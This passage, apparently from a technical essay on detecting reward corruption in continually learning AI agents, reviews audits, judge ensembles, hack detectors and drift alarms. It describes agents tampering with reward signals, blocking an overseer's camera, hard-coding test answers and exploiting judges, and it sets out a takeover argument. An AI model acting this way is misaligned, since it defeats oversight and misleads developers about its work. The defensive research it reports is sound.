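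3. Its prior doesn't strongly favour the task over the signal.
4. A test is cheap under either hypothesis.
5. An agent with enough available actions can probably secure lasting control of the signal.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can defeat people who try to stop it.

Suppose a camera reads a score from a screen and sends it to the agent. The agent can test whether its reward depends on the task or on the camera's signal by briefly holding a card with the highest score in front of the camera. The card should make no difference if reward depends on the task, but the agent receives a high reward, as the signal hypothesis predicts. If the agent had given that hypothesis a probability of 1%, and thought a high reward during the test only 1% likely otherwise, it now gives the hypothesis about 50%. A second test with the same result raises that to 99%.

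The first four assumptions lead the agent to interfere with its reward, and the last two lead to catastrophe because an agent trying to protect the signal for as long as possible can always use more resources. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the researchers' conclusion that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

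But the card test can't count against the hypothesis that reward is evidence about the task and that the agent has just corrupted this evidence, because that hypothesis also predicts a high reading. The result moves the agent towards believing that reward is the signal itself only if it had neglected this possibility or had a prior against it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third assumption. A firm prior that reward refers to the task might look over-confident elsewhere, but it would protect the agent here.

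Cohen and colleagues discuss several remedies, including quantilisation and inferring the reward from people, and have concerns about each. Another is myopia, where the agent ignores the later consequences of its actions. *MONA* (2025) includes a small test of this idea. An agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, but its designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. With two boxes, an honest agent gets an observed and true reward of 1, before a small penalty for each step. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes, for an observed reward of 2 and a true reward of 0.

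With MONA, the agent learns from an overseer's approval of each step and not from the points that come later, so it gains nothing from blocking the camera unless the overseer approves of that step. In this test, the approval came from a policy that was optimal for the true reward, and developers of a real system don't have such a policy.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training an agent with reward doesn't necessarily make it pursue reward. Policy gradients only make rewarded behaviour more likely, so an agent rewarded for eating pizza may end up wanting pizza without having any goal that concerns reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward without pizza over pizza without reward.

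A commenter on Cohen's essay argues that a monk may know narcotics would feel better than any meditation and still refuse them because they would change what he cares about. An agent could likewise form and understand the signal hypothesis but decline to act on it.

The objection shows that reinforcement learning doesn't produce reward-seekers by definition, but it doesn't show that they can't arise. Turner also limits it to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. An agent that plans with such a model, and refines its idea of success by observing which outcomes bring reward, could still satisfy the first four of Cohen's assumptions.

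The objection is also less reassuring for a continual learner. *Two notions of a goal* points out that a continual learner acts on its goals while reward is still changing them, whereas an agent whose training has ended only acts on them. Suppose an assistant has no interest in reward but accidentally edits a test file once in 10,000 tasks, and the edit makes the tests pass. The resulting reward makes another such edit more likely. The assistant can come to tamper habitually without ever reasoning about its reward, and unlike the monk, it never had the chance to refuse.

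Language models can reason about what grades them. In 2025, OpenAI researchers published examples of a model in training writing out plans to pass coding tests without solving the task. The model distinguished passing the test from doing the task, which makes the first assumption more plausible. But the examples don't settle Turner's question. A model may plan to cheat because training rewarded similar plans, or because it treats passing the test as the task. To identify a reward optimiser in his sense, researchers would also have to test whether the model turns down a completed task that comes with no reward.

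### Estimating trust while learning

The robot with a fixed c never reconsiders how reliable its sensors are in general. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, propose a learner that keeps revising its trust in feedback. Their Monitor-Trust-Regulator framework adds a second loop to ordinary training:

- The monitor records how the learner is changing, including how far its policy drifts, how consistently it prefers the same action and how much its entropy fluctuates.
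- The trust estimator turns these records into a weight w between 0 and 1.
- The regulator multiplies each update by w, so the learner changes less when trust is low.

In the main experiments, the estimator sorted recent records into a stable and an unstable group every 1,000 steps, and w was the probability that a record belonged to the stable group. Zhang and colleagues added this method to PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and trained simulated robots for 300,000 steps with five random seeds. In the first test below, each reward had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random value. In the second, rewards were replaced only in one region of states.

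| Test on the HalfCheetah running task | PPO | PPO with trust estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption everywhere, mean return | 804.6 | 854.4 |
| Corruption everywhere, worst case | 383.1 | 633.5 |
| Corruption in one region, mean return | 1,054.0 | 1,914.3 |

The difference of 50 in the first row is weak evidence. The standard deviations are 136.6 and 103.3, and if these describe variation across five seeds, the difference has a standard error of about 77. The paper also gives the same figures in two places but describes the averaging differently. The worst case improved more, but a simpler version that monitored only policy drift did even better there, at 710.7. The difference for corruption in one region is much larger. The extra loop added only about 4% to training time.

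Random replacement everywhere is also closer to noise than to reward corruption. It shrinks the differences between average rewards but keeps their order, so a learner that averages over enough experience can still find the best actions. Corruption in one region can change the order because it alters average rewards only there. Neither test includes a signal that is consistently false, like the shower sensor. Such a signal could produce a smoothly converging policy, which the estimator would class as stable and treat as reliable.

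In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues reversed every reward for the first 30% of training. They report that trust was low during this period and recovered after the rewards became correct. But trust also took time to form in a run whose rewards had only unbiased noise, so the low start may be normal for early training. A run with clean rewards would have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

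The same problem affects their claim that a network can recover its accuracy without recovering from false beliefs. They trained a small network to label digits and, for the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps, labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. After they corrected the labels, accuracy rose to about 98% but entropy stayed low, and they interpret the low entropy as a lasting effect of the false labels. Entropy distinguished the false-label phase from the later one with an AUROC of 0.81. But entropy normally falls as a network learns, so it might separate early from late training just as well if every label had been correct. A network that is right 98% of the time should have low entropy whatever labels it saw first.

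## Detecting corruption by checking rewards against other evidence

The trust estimator can miss a consistently false reward because it measures only how the learner is changing. Developers need evidence from outside the situation that produced the reward to detect that it is false.

### Reports from another state

Everitt and colleagues model this kind of evidence as decoupled feedback. In each state, the house robot receives a report on a randomly chosen state, which may not be the one it is in. In the kitchen, for example, the robot could ask a person whether standing in the shower is useful.

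In the earlier example, two states, A and B, each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. Decoupled feedback reduces the three possibilities left by ordinary feedback to one.

| Feedback | Report received in A | Report received in B | Possible true rewards of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A is 0 | B is 1 | 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 |
| Decoupled | A is 0, B is 1 | A is 0, B is 1 | 0 and 1 |

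With decoupled feedback, any other pair of true rewards would make the reports made in both states wrong. Both states would then have to be corrupt, which the robot knows is impossible.

The argument assumes that corruption depends on where the robot receives a report, not on which state the report describes. A wet sensor may garble every report the robot receives in the shower without affecting those it receives in the kitchen.

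Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn every true reward if each state meets at least one of two conditions:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from a safe state, which is never corrupt.
- The agent can observe it from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that can be corrupt.

If q is 2, four observers could split two against two, but five are enough because at most two are wrong and the remaining majority reports the true reward. Under these conditions, the CR agent's average regret falls to zero, whereas with ordinary feedback it could reach 0.99.

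The proof shows that learning is possible, but its time limit is far too long to be useful. The agent explores at random. With 10 states, 4 actions and an average of at most 5 steps between any two states, the limit is about 21 billion steps.

A majority vote also fails when the observers share a fault. If five raters all read the same misleading summary of a patch, they may all give the same wrong score. More than q observers are then wrong, so the theorem no longer applies. If every observer could be wrong in a consistent way, the agent can't distinguish a world with that corruption from one with none. Everitt and colleagues consider their assumption natural for faulty sensors, but suggest that biased or irrational people need a different analysis.

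### Random audits

A developer can approximate a safe observer by having a careful judge re-examine some of the agent's past work. For the coding assistant, an engineer might run a saved patch on new tests, look for hidden faults and compare the resulting score with the logged reward. The judge's scores must never be used in training. Otherwise the assistant would learn to satisfy the judge, and the judge's mistakes would become another source of reward corruption.

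If a share p of episodes have corrupt rewards, n random audits miss all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer needs

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

To have a 95% chance of catching at least one corrupt episode, an auditor must check 299 random episodes if 1% are corrupt and 2,995 if 0.1% are. A clean result from 299 audits therefore doesn't rule out rarer faults, since a fault that affects one episode in a thousand would escape them about 74% of the time.

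These numbers assume a judge who never misses a fault, and such a judge is slow. If each audit takes ten minutes, 299 audits take about 50 hours. At Cursor's fastest pace of one checkpoint every five hours, auditing each checkpoint at the 1% level would take ten engineers working without a break, and the 0.1% level would take a hundred. Spreading 299 audits over a day's five checkpoints takes less work, but each checkpoint then gets only about 60 audits, which gives a 45% chance of catching a 1% fault that appeared in the latest one.

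Random audits work well even against a learner that adapts, because the learner gets no reward for passing them. They can still become less useful over time. Developers repair only the faults the judge finds, so after many rounds most of the remaining faults will be ones the judge can't detect.

### High rewards and dropped episodes

Auditing the episodes with the highest rewards first can save a lot of work, because some faults inflate rewards and training then makes similar episodes more common. Suppose 100 of a day's 10,000 episodes have corrupt rewards, and 80 of these are among the 500 with the highest rewards. The corruption rate in this group is 16%, so auditing 18 of the 500 at random gives a 95% chance of finding a corrupt reward.

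The 16% rate applies only to the high-reward episodes, and the overall rate is 1%. To estimate the overall rate, the developer must also sample the other 9,500 episodes and weight each group's rate by its share of the total: 0.05 × 16% + 0.95 × 0.21% ≈ 1%. The second sample can also catch faults that lower rewards. If glare makes the robot's sensor show 0 in a clean hall, an audit of high rewards will miss the fault.

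Episodes that the developer drops before training need auditing too. Composer's broken tool calls caused harm because Cursor discarded them, so an audit of the remaining data would have missed them.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows a similar problem with looking only at successful runs. The study gave coding agents difficult programming problems in a folder where they could read and edit the test files. On 145 well-specified problems, Anthropic's agent Claude Code hard-coded test answers three times, and two of those attempts failed the visible tests. It also wrote 30 heuristic solutions, which exploit patterns in the tests without solving the general problem, and 24 of these failed too. An audit of only the runs that passed would have missed 26 of the 33 cases. The safest approach is to draw the sample from the raw log, before any filter removes episodes.

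### Looking for spikes in the reward

A developer without a judge can sometimes detect corruption by comparing the observed rewards of different states. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually between similar states. The designers supply a distance between states, and the true rewards of any two states differ by at most that distance. A corrupt state then appears as a spike, with an observed reward that differs from those of nearby states by more than the distance allows.

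Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state, count its conflicts, which are the other states whose observed rewards differ from its own by more than the distance between them.
2. Sort the states, with the most conflicts first.
3. Go down the list and compare each state with all those not yet marked as corrupt. If it still has a conflict, mark it.
4. Stop at the first state with no remaining conflicts.

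This method finds every corrupt state if each has more conflicts with honest states than any honest state has in total. Mancuso and colleagues also allow adding up the sizes of the conflicts instead of counting them.

They tested the method on a grid of 25 tiles, with the number of moves between tiles as the distance. The true reward falls from 10 at the goal, in one corner, to 6 along the two far edges. Two other corners have a true reward of 6 but show 11. Next to each is a tile that shows 7, so the two displayed rewards differ by 4 although the tiles are one move apart. Each corrupt corner has eight conflicts, and no uncorrupted tile has more than two. Once the algorithm has marked both corners, no conflicts remain and it stops.

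The agent then replaces a marked tile's reward with the lowest value that the honest tiles allow. For each corner, this is 7 − 1 = 6, the true reward. The table shows the results with PPO as the learning algorithm.

| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from observed rewards | 73 | 48 | 5,421 |
| Learns from true rewards | 64 | 64 | 31,410 |
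| Uses the spike detector | 64 | 64 | 57,000 |

In a second grid, where the best route had to cross corrupt tiles, the detector again led to the best policy. Learning with the detector took about twice as many episodes as learning from the true rewards. Mancuso and colleagues caution that their episode counts are noisy.

The detector misses corruption that is broad and smooth. Suppose a fault makes the observed reward rise by 1 with each move towards the wrong corner, across the whole grid. No two tiles' rewards differ by more than the distance between the tiles, so the algorithm stops at the first tile without marking anything. The thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o's training may have been more like this slope than a spike, if answers earned slightly more reward for each increase in agreement.

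The detector can also reject a correct reward. Changing one character can break a working program, so when distance is measured by similarity of text, the true reward for code can change sharply over a short distance. A useful measure of distance would have to compare how programs behave, which is much harder.

The method is weak against an adapting learner if its corrected rewards are used for training, because the learner can still benefit from any false reward that rises gently enough. The tests covered only fixed corruption. Comparing every pair among 10,000 episodes takes about 50 million comparisons, which requires little compute for a simple numerical distance but a lot if a language model has to judge each pair. Instead of training on the corrected rewards, a developer could use the method to choose what to audit. Mancuso and colleagues suggest asking a supervisor about the states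 whose true reward is most uncertain given the uncorrupted states, though they did not test this.

### Disagreement among judges

Another approach is to have several reward models or language-model judges score the same answer and treat disagreement as a warning. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reviews the early results. In 2022, Gleave and Irving found that disagreement was only weakly related to a reward model's actual errors, and that using it to choose examples for human labelling worked no better than choosing at random. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models shared some errors.

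Suppose three judges score two patches:

| Patch | Judges' scores | Average | True reward | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides a deeper fault | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | None |
| Uses an unusual method | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | High |

Disagreement would send the engineer to the wrong patch. Afrin and Shihab explain why by splitting each judge's error into a part that all judges share and an independent part of their own. With J judges whose scores are on the same scale,

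variance of the average score's error = shared variance + individual variance / J

average disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1) / J

The second formula does not include the shared variance. Their proof that no calculation on the scores can recover the shared error resembles the mirror-world argument. If an answer's true reward rises by some amount and every judge's error falls by the same amount, every score stays the same.

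Adding judges therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In one comparison by Afrin and Shihab, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. Their formula gives this figure if the models' errors have an average correlation of about 0.56.

Optimisation makes the shared error more harmful. If a model writes K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score, it tends to pick answers that all the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit on the expected overstatement that grows with √(log K), so going from 2 answers to 32 multiplies the limit by about 2.2. In a test on 120 maths problems with 32 answers each, five judges together chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test is weak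 evidence about stronger models.

A learner can also exploit a group of judges during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model whose reward was the average verdict of four language models. Its accuracy on school maths problems rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. One judge was the model in training, so the group wasn't fully independent of the learner, but the other three judges never changed.

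Disagreement can still help direct human attention. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) combines several detectors and tests them on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes. The combination's F1 score, which reflects both the share of alarms that are correct and the share of hacks found, stayed above 75% at every setting tested. Cases that only one or two detectors flagged were often subtle hacks that didn't fit a single category. A live system needs one extra model call per judge for each episode, and four calls may give little more information than one or two.

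### How well language models detect reward hacking

A language model can also audit an agent by reading a record of its work and deciding whether it cheated. The best recent results look strong, but they depend heavily on the kind of work.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines eleven public datasets into one benchmark and tests six language models on 5,021 examples from six of those datasets. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 long coding sessions that Claude Code generated and engineers checked. Of these sessions, 249 contain no hack. The table also includes figures that Gabor and colleagues report from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models.

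| Test | Detector | Detection result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvilGenie | GPT-5 | Missed 16.7% of about a dozen hacks | 1% |
| METR's study of GPT-5 | METR's judge | Missed 16.7% of hacks | 4.6% |
| RH-Detect | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% accuracy, AUROC 0.960 | 2.2% |
| RH-Detect | Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% accuracy, AUROC 0.962 | 3.5% |
| RH-Detect | GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% accuracy, AUROC 0.817 | 35.3% |
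| TRACE | GPT-5.2 | F1 of 45% for single sessions, 63% in groups | 3.5% of clean sessions flagged by all three of the best models |

The EvilGenie result may be too favourable. People reviewed every run that an automatic check had flagged but only spot-checked the rest, so they may have missed some hacks. Gabor and colleagues also cite research in which judges did much worse on larger software projects than on contest problems.

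Quan and colleagues found a similar gap. Of the models they tested on all six datasets, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on long sessions with tool use than on the other examples, largely because they missed hacks. Deployed coding agents produce this kind of long session. The two kinds of data also differ in other ways, such as how people labelled them, so length and tool use may not explain the whole gap.

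In TRACE, GPT-5.2 did better when it could compare up to ten sessions at once. All the models Deshpande and colleagues tested identified the type of hack better when more sessions in the group were honest, which suits live systems where most work is honest. But the models often judged a hack acceptable because the user had accepted the result. If a programmer keeps a patch that hides a fault, a model judging the session may repeat the error that already corrupted the reward. Developers could reduce this risk by hiding the user's reaction from the model.

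Checking with held-out tests, which the agent never sees, takes fewer resources. In EvilGenie, 14 runs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed both sets of tests, so passing both doesn't rule out a shortcut.

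False alarms matter more when hacks are rare. If 1% of 10,000 episodes contain a hack, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 2.2% flags about 218 honest episodes. Even if it finds all 100 hacks, about two-thirds of its alarms are false. GPT-5 Nano's false-alarm rate of 35.3% would produce about 3,500 false alarms.

A language model can nevertheless make frequent audits practical. A judge with METR's error rates misses one hack in six. If 1% of episodes contain hacks, it must read 358 random episodes to have a 95% chance of flagging at least one hack, compared with 299 for a judge that misses none. It would flag about 19 episodes, of which about 3 would be real hacks. At ten minutes each, one engineer could check them in about three hours, within Cursor's five-hour cycle. The engineer should also check a few episodes that the judge passed, because the judge may mostly miss one kind of hack.

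None of these benchmarks tests a learner that adapts to the detector. Quan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect hacks on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, repeating this for each dataset. Average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one dataset it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A learner that discovers a new kind of hack may likewise present the detector with cases unlike those it was trained on. If the detector's verdicts also count towards the reward, training will favour the hacks it misses, so developers need to keep at least one judge out of the learner's training.

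## Detecting over-confidence and drift with running statistics

Auditing whether rewards were right takes too much expert time to repeat thoroughly after every update. A quicker check is to give each new checkpoint the same short test and compare the results with earlier ones. The test can show how learning from false rewards has changed the agent, but not which rewards were false.

### Five statistics to track

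Three of the statistics in the table need a fixed set of questions with known answers, while entropy and distance from a frozen checkpoint need only the questions. Coverage is the share of questions for which the model's set of plausible answers contains the right one.

| Statistic | A failure it shows | A failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | The model becomes surer without being right more often | Over-confidence on some questions that under-confidence on others cancels |
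| Discrimination (AUROC) | High confidence no longer picks out the right answers | A general rise in confidence that keeps the ranking |
| Output entropy | The model settles on a few answers | Whether those answers are right |
| KL divergence from a frozen checkpoint | A large change in behaviour | A small change that does great harm |
| Coverage of prediction sets | The model nearly rules out answers that are right | Sets so large that they are useless |

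The test questions have to stay out of training, and their answers have to come from a more trustworthy source than a log of which patches programmers kept.

An agent that learns through text needs to take the test with its current notes loaded. *Agent Drift* (2026) argues that agents can drift with no change to their weights, because shared memory carries their earlier behaviour into later tasks. Comparing the weights before and after would not detect this drift.

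### When a model starts out almost certain

Suppose every test question has two options. A model assigns 97% probability to its preferred option each time but is right only 60% of the time, so its calibration error is 0.37. Training then doubles the gap between its scores for the two options, which squares the odds and raises its confidence to 99.9%. The calibration error rises by only 0.03, to 0.40, and can't go higher while accuracy stays at 60%.

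The developer can make the change visible by dividing the scores by a fixed temperature before measuring confidence. A temperature of 8.6 lowers the original model's confidence to 60%, which matches its accuracy. With the same temperature, the new model's confidence is 69%, so the error rises from 0 to 0.09. Sumit and colleagues detected the drift this way in their self-training experiment. Fitting a new temperature after every update would remove the signal.

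### Distance from a checkpoint and loss of safety

A model's measured distance from a frozen checkpoint depends on the prompts used. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) attributes forgetting to drift on the kind of text a model first trained on, and finds that learning new material need not cause it. Its experiments mostly used very small models, but they suggest measuring the distance on old kinds of prompts as well as new ones.

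There is no single distance at which drift becomes dangerous. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two safety-tuned models on 3,000 harmless examples, chosen either at random or by gradient size. An example has a large gradient if learning from it requires a large change in the weights. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get past the model's safety training.

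| Model | Training examples | KL divergence from the safety-tuned model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradients | 0.06 | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.11 | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Moderate gradients | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.25 | 18.4% |

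For each model, more attacks succeeded at greater distances. But Qwen at a distance of 0.17 was much safer than Llama at 0.14, so an alarm level that suits one model may not suit another.

General ability tests can miss a loss of safety. In a longer experiment, Bach and colleagues trained Qwen on four harmless tasks in turn. The attack success rate, averaged over the four resulting checkpoints, was 36.7% with ordinary training and 10.2% when they trained only on examples with moderate gradients. But scores on four tests of reasoning and common sense differed by less than two points. Penalising KL divergence from the safety-tuned model lowered the average attack success rate only to 33.5%. The rate also varied widely from one stage of training to the next, so a developer who tests only occasionally could miss the worst checkpoint.

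A measure called VISAGE might give an earlier warning. It is the average share of attacks that still fail after random changes to the weights in 100 directions. Safety often collapses abruptly once the weights have moved far enough, and a lower VISAGE score suggests that the model is closer to that point. Qwen's score fell from 78.5 to 57.0 after training on random examples. But its ordinary attack success rate had already risen by then, so the experiment doesn't show that VISAGE changes first.

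*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani et al., 2025) treats this loss of safety as a form of forgetting. Its most effective remedy was to store harmful prompts with the safety-tuned model's outputs and include them in later training. Developers who do this need separate prompts for monitoring, because the model may stay safe on the stored prompts after it has become unsafe on others.

### Coverage as an early sign

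Accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes, and the correct answer can lose a lot of probability before then. *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) tracks this decline through the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the most likely wrong one. A shrinking margin is a reason for concern, but predicting forgetting from it is hard. Five predictions based on the paper's simplified model of training failed on new data.

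Coverage also responds to changes below the top answer. A standard method, conformal prediction, builds the sets of plausible answers in three steps:

1. Take 200 labelled questions that the model never trains on. For each one, record −log(probability of the right answer), which is high when the right answer surprises the model.
2. Sort these scores. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 181st smallest, because 201 × 0.9 is 180.9.
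3. For a new question, include every answer whose own score is no higher than the threshold.

The sets are guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, but only while the new questions come from the same source and the model stays the same.

Suppose the threshold is 2.3, so the set includes answers with a probability of about 10% or more. A model assigns four answers probabilities of 70%, 16%, 9% and 5%, and the second answer is right, so the set contains the right answer. If training squares the odds between answers, the probabilities become about 93%, 5%, 1.5% and 0.5%, and the right answer drops out of the set. Accuracy doesn't change, because the top answer was wrong both times.

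In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) measured this effect in five models with 410 million to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on several sequences of tasks and kept using the thresholds from before the updates. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Across all the models and seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by 5.4.

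This is direct evidence that coverage can reveal damage that accuracy misses. The evidence that coverage gives an early warning is weaker. Shihab and colleagues write that coverage deteriorates several steps before accuracy shows a comparable drop, but they don't tabulate the lead time, and their main comparison uses losses at the end of each sequence. In the sequence they follow in most detail, average coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.67 after the first task and then fluctuated, but no collapse in accuracy followed. Average accuracy stayed within five points throughout.

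The largest single drop in that sequence is also less impressive than it looks. Coverage on one task fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after training on an unrelated task, while accuracy changed by only two points. But the task had three possible answers and the model started at 30% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, so accuracy had almost no room to fall.

Coverage can also fall without a serious loss of accuracy afterwards. When Shihab and colleagues mixed earlier examples into the training of Llama-3 8B, its accuracy fell by only 1.7 points on their hardest sequence, but coverage fell by 22.8 points. Users who rely on the model's uncertainty would be badly misled even if its accuracy never got worse.

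Keeping 200 labelled examples for each task and refitting that task's threshold after every update reduced the average loss of coverage from 20.6 points to 1.5. A developer who also wants to detect drift should measure coverage with the old threshold before refitting, because refitting hides the change. The size of the answer sets also matters, because a new threshold can restore coverage just by admitting more answers.

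### Model Collapse Step

Entropy is cheap to measure, but a high value doesn't mean that a model is healthy. He and colleagues found that two base models started with higher entropy than versions trained further on example solutions, yet collapsed sooner under majority-vote rewards. They turned this collapse into a measurement, the Model Collapse Step:

1. Train a copy of the model on maths problems, using its own majority votes as the reward.
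2. Track how often these rewards agree with the rewards that the correct answers would give.
3. Record the step at which agreement falls below 1%.

A model whose confidence usually favours right answers should last longer, because the votes then reinforce more right answers than wrong ones.

He and colleagues tested seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. They compared each model's collapse step with how much the model improved on a set of competition problems after ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. Models that collapsed later improved more. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which compares how often a model succeeds at least once in 256 attempts with how often it succeeds in a single attempt. The alternative also fails on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses 256 times will almost certainly pick the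 right answer.

With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven models failed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. The tests used about 1.19 billion tokens in total, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion for full training with correct answers. The ranking of the models stayed fairly stable across different settings.

The correlation is based on only seven models, whose collapse steps form two widely separated groups. Much of it could come from the difference between the groups, in which case the measure would be less useful for comparing similar models. Finding the collapse step also requires an answer key, because the 1% criterion compares the majority-vote rewards with correct ones. He and colleagues describe the method as needing no correct answers, but this is true only of the training.

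For a continual learner, a developer could run the test on copies of successive checkpoints and discard the copies afterwards. A much earlier collapse would suggest that the model's confidence had become a worse guide to correctness. This use is untested, since He and colleagues compared different models rather than one model over time. The test takes an average of about 170 million tokens per model, so it suits occasional checks better than a check after every update.

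### Posterior predictive checks

An agent that assigns explicit probabilities to hypotheses can check its beliefs more directly with a posterior predictive check. It samples hypotheses according to their current probabilities, simulates data from each, and compares the simulations with the data it observed. If almost none of the simulations resemble the observed data, the hypotheses probably leave something out.

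This check flags the agent that considered only payout rates of 1% and 5% for arm B. After eight payouts in ten pulls, Bayes' rule made that agent almost certain that the rate was 5%, but almost none of its simulated runs would contain that many payouts.

The result of a check depends on which feature of the data the agent compares with its model's predictions. The instructor who came to believe that criticism works better than praise had records that matched the predicted average changes exactly, so checking those averages finds no error. But the instructor's model also predicts that, among praised students, each extra point on the first performance brings an extra point on the second. In reality the two performances are unrelated, so checking that relationship would reveal the error.

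No choice of feature helps if the agent has never taken the action in question. The greedy agent with a Beta(1, 99) prior pulls only arm A, whose payout rate it knows. All its predictions about A are right, and it has no results from B. The hypotheses that B pays out 1% of the time and 80% of the time predict the same data, so both pass the check equally well.

The designer can test the prior by having the agent pull B five times. Under the Beta(1, 99) prior, the chance of two or more payouts is about 0.2%. If B really pays 80% of the time, the chance is over 99%, so five pulls will almost certainly expose the bad prior, while ordinary updating would take about 164 pulls to make the agent prefer B. If B pays out at least twice, the designer can replace the prior instead of waiting for the data to overcome it. If the prior was right, the agent loses about 2.5 payouts on average by making the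 five pulls.

For a coding assistant, the equivalent is to request a few rewrites, run them in a copy of the system and compare the results with the assistant's predictions.

### A change alarm

These statistics all vary somewhat from one checkpoint to the next, so the developer has to separate drift from noise. If coverage measured on 225 freshly drawn questions is 0.90, its standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 225) = 0.02, so a real drop to 0.88 is no larger than ordinary variation.

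CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, detects such a drop by adding up small shortfalls. The shortfall here is 0.90 minus the measured coverage. After each reading,

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + shortfall − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary noise from building up. Suppose it is 0.01 and the alarm sounds when the sum passes 0.08. Eight readings taken after coverage has dropped to 0.88 might look like this:

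| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Sum | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

No single shortfall is more than two standard deviations, but the sum sets off the alarm at the eighth reading. According to standard tables, a one-sided CUSUM takes an average of 8.4 readings to detect a drop of this size and averages 336 readings between false alarms. At Cursor's fastest pace of one checkpoint every five hours, these are about 42 hours and 70 days. An alarm triggered only by a single reading three standard deviations from the mean would take an average of 44 readings to detect the same drop.

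A developer who runs a separate alarm of this kind on each of five statistics should expect a false alarm about every two weeks, if the statistics vary independently. Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund shows how much. Let d be the real drop minus the allowance, and b the threshold, both in standard deviations, with 1.166 added to b. Then

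average wait ≈ (e^(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²)

| Allowance | Threshold | Readings between false alarms | Readings to detect a drop of 0.02 | Readings to detect a drop of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 338 | 8 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 938 | 10 | 142 |
| 0.0025 | 0.19 | 343 | 12 | 56 |

A smaller allowance helps detect small drops, but larger ones then take longer to detect. Reducing the noise helps more. With 900 questions per reading instead of 225, the standard deviation is 0.01, and an alarm with the same false-alarm rate can detect a drop of 0.005 in about 23 readings. These figures assume that the noise in each reading is independent of the noise in the previous one. Errors that persist from one checkpoint to the next would cause more false alarms.

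Slow drift is the hardest to detect, especially if the developer keeps updating the baseline. Suppose coverage falls by 0.001 with every update. If the developer compares each reading with the original 0.90, the shortfall exceeds the allowance after ten updates, and the alarm usually sounds after about twenty. But if the developer compares each reading with the average of the previous ten, the expected shortfall is always 0.0055, which is less than the allowance. Only noise can then set off the alarm, and coverage could fall by 0.20 over 200 updates without a clear signal. A fixed baseline avoids this, although it will also set off alarms for changes the developer wanted.

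### The claim that agents diverge after 1,000 interactions

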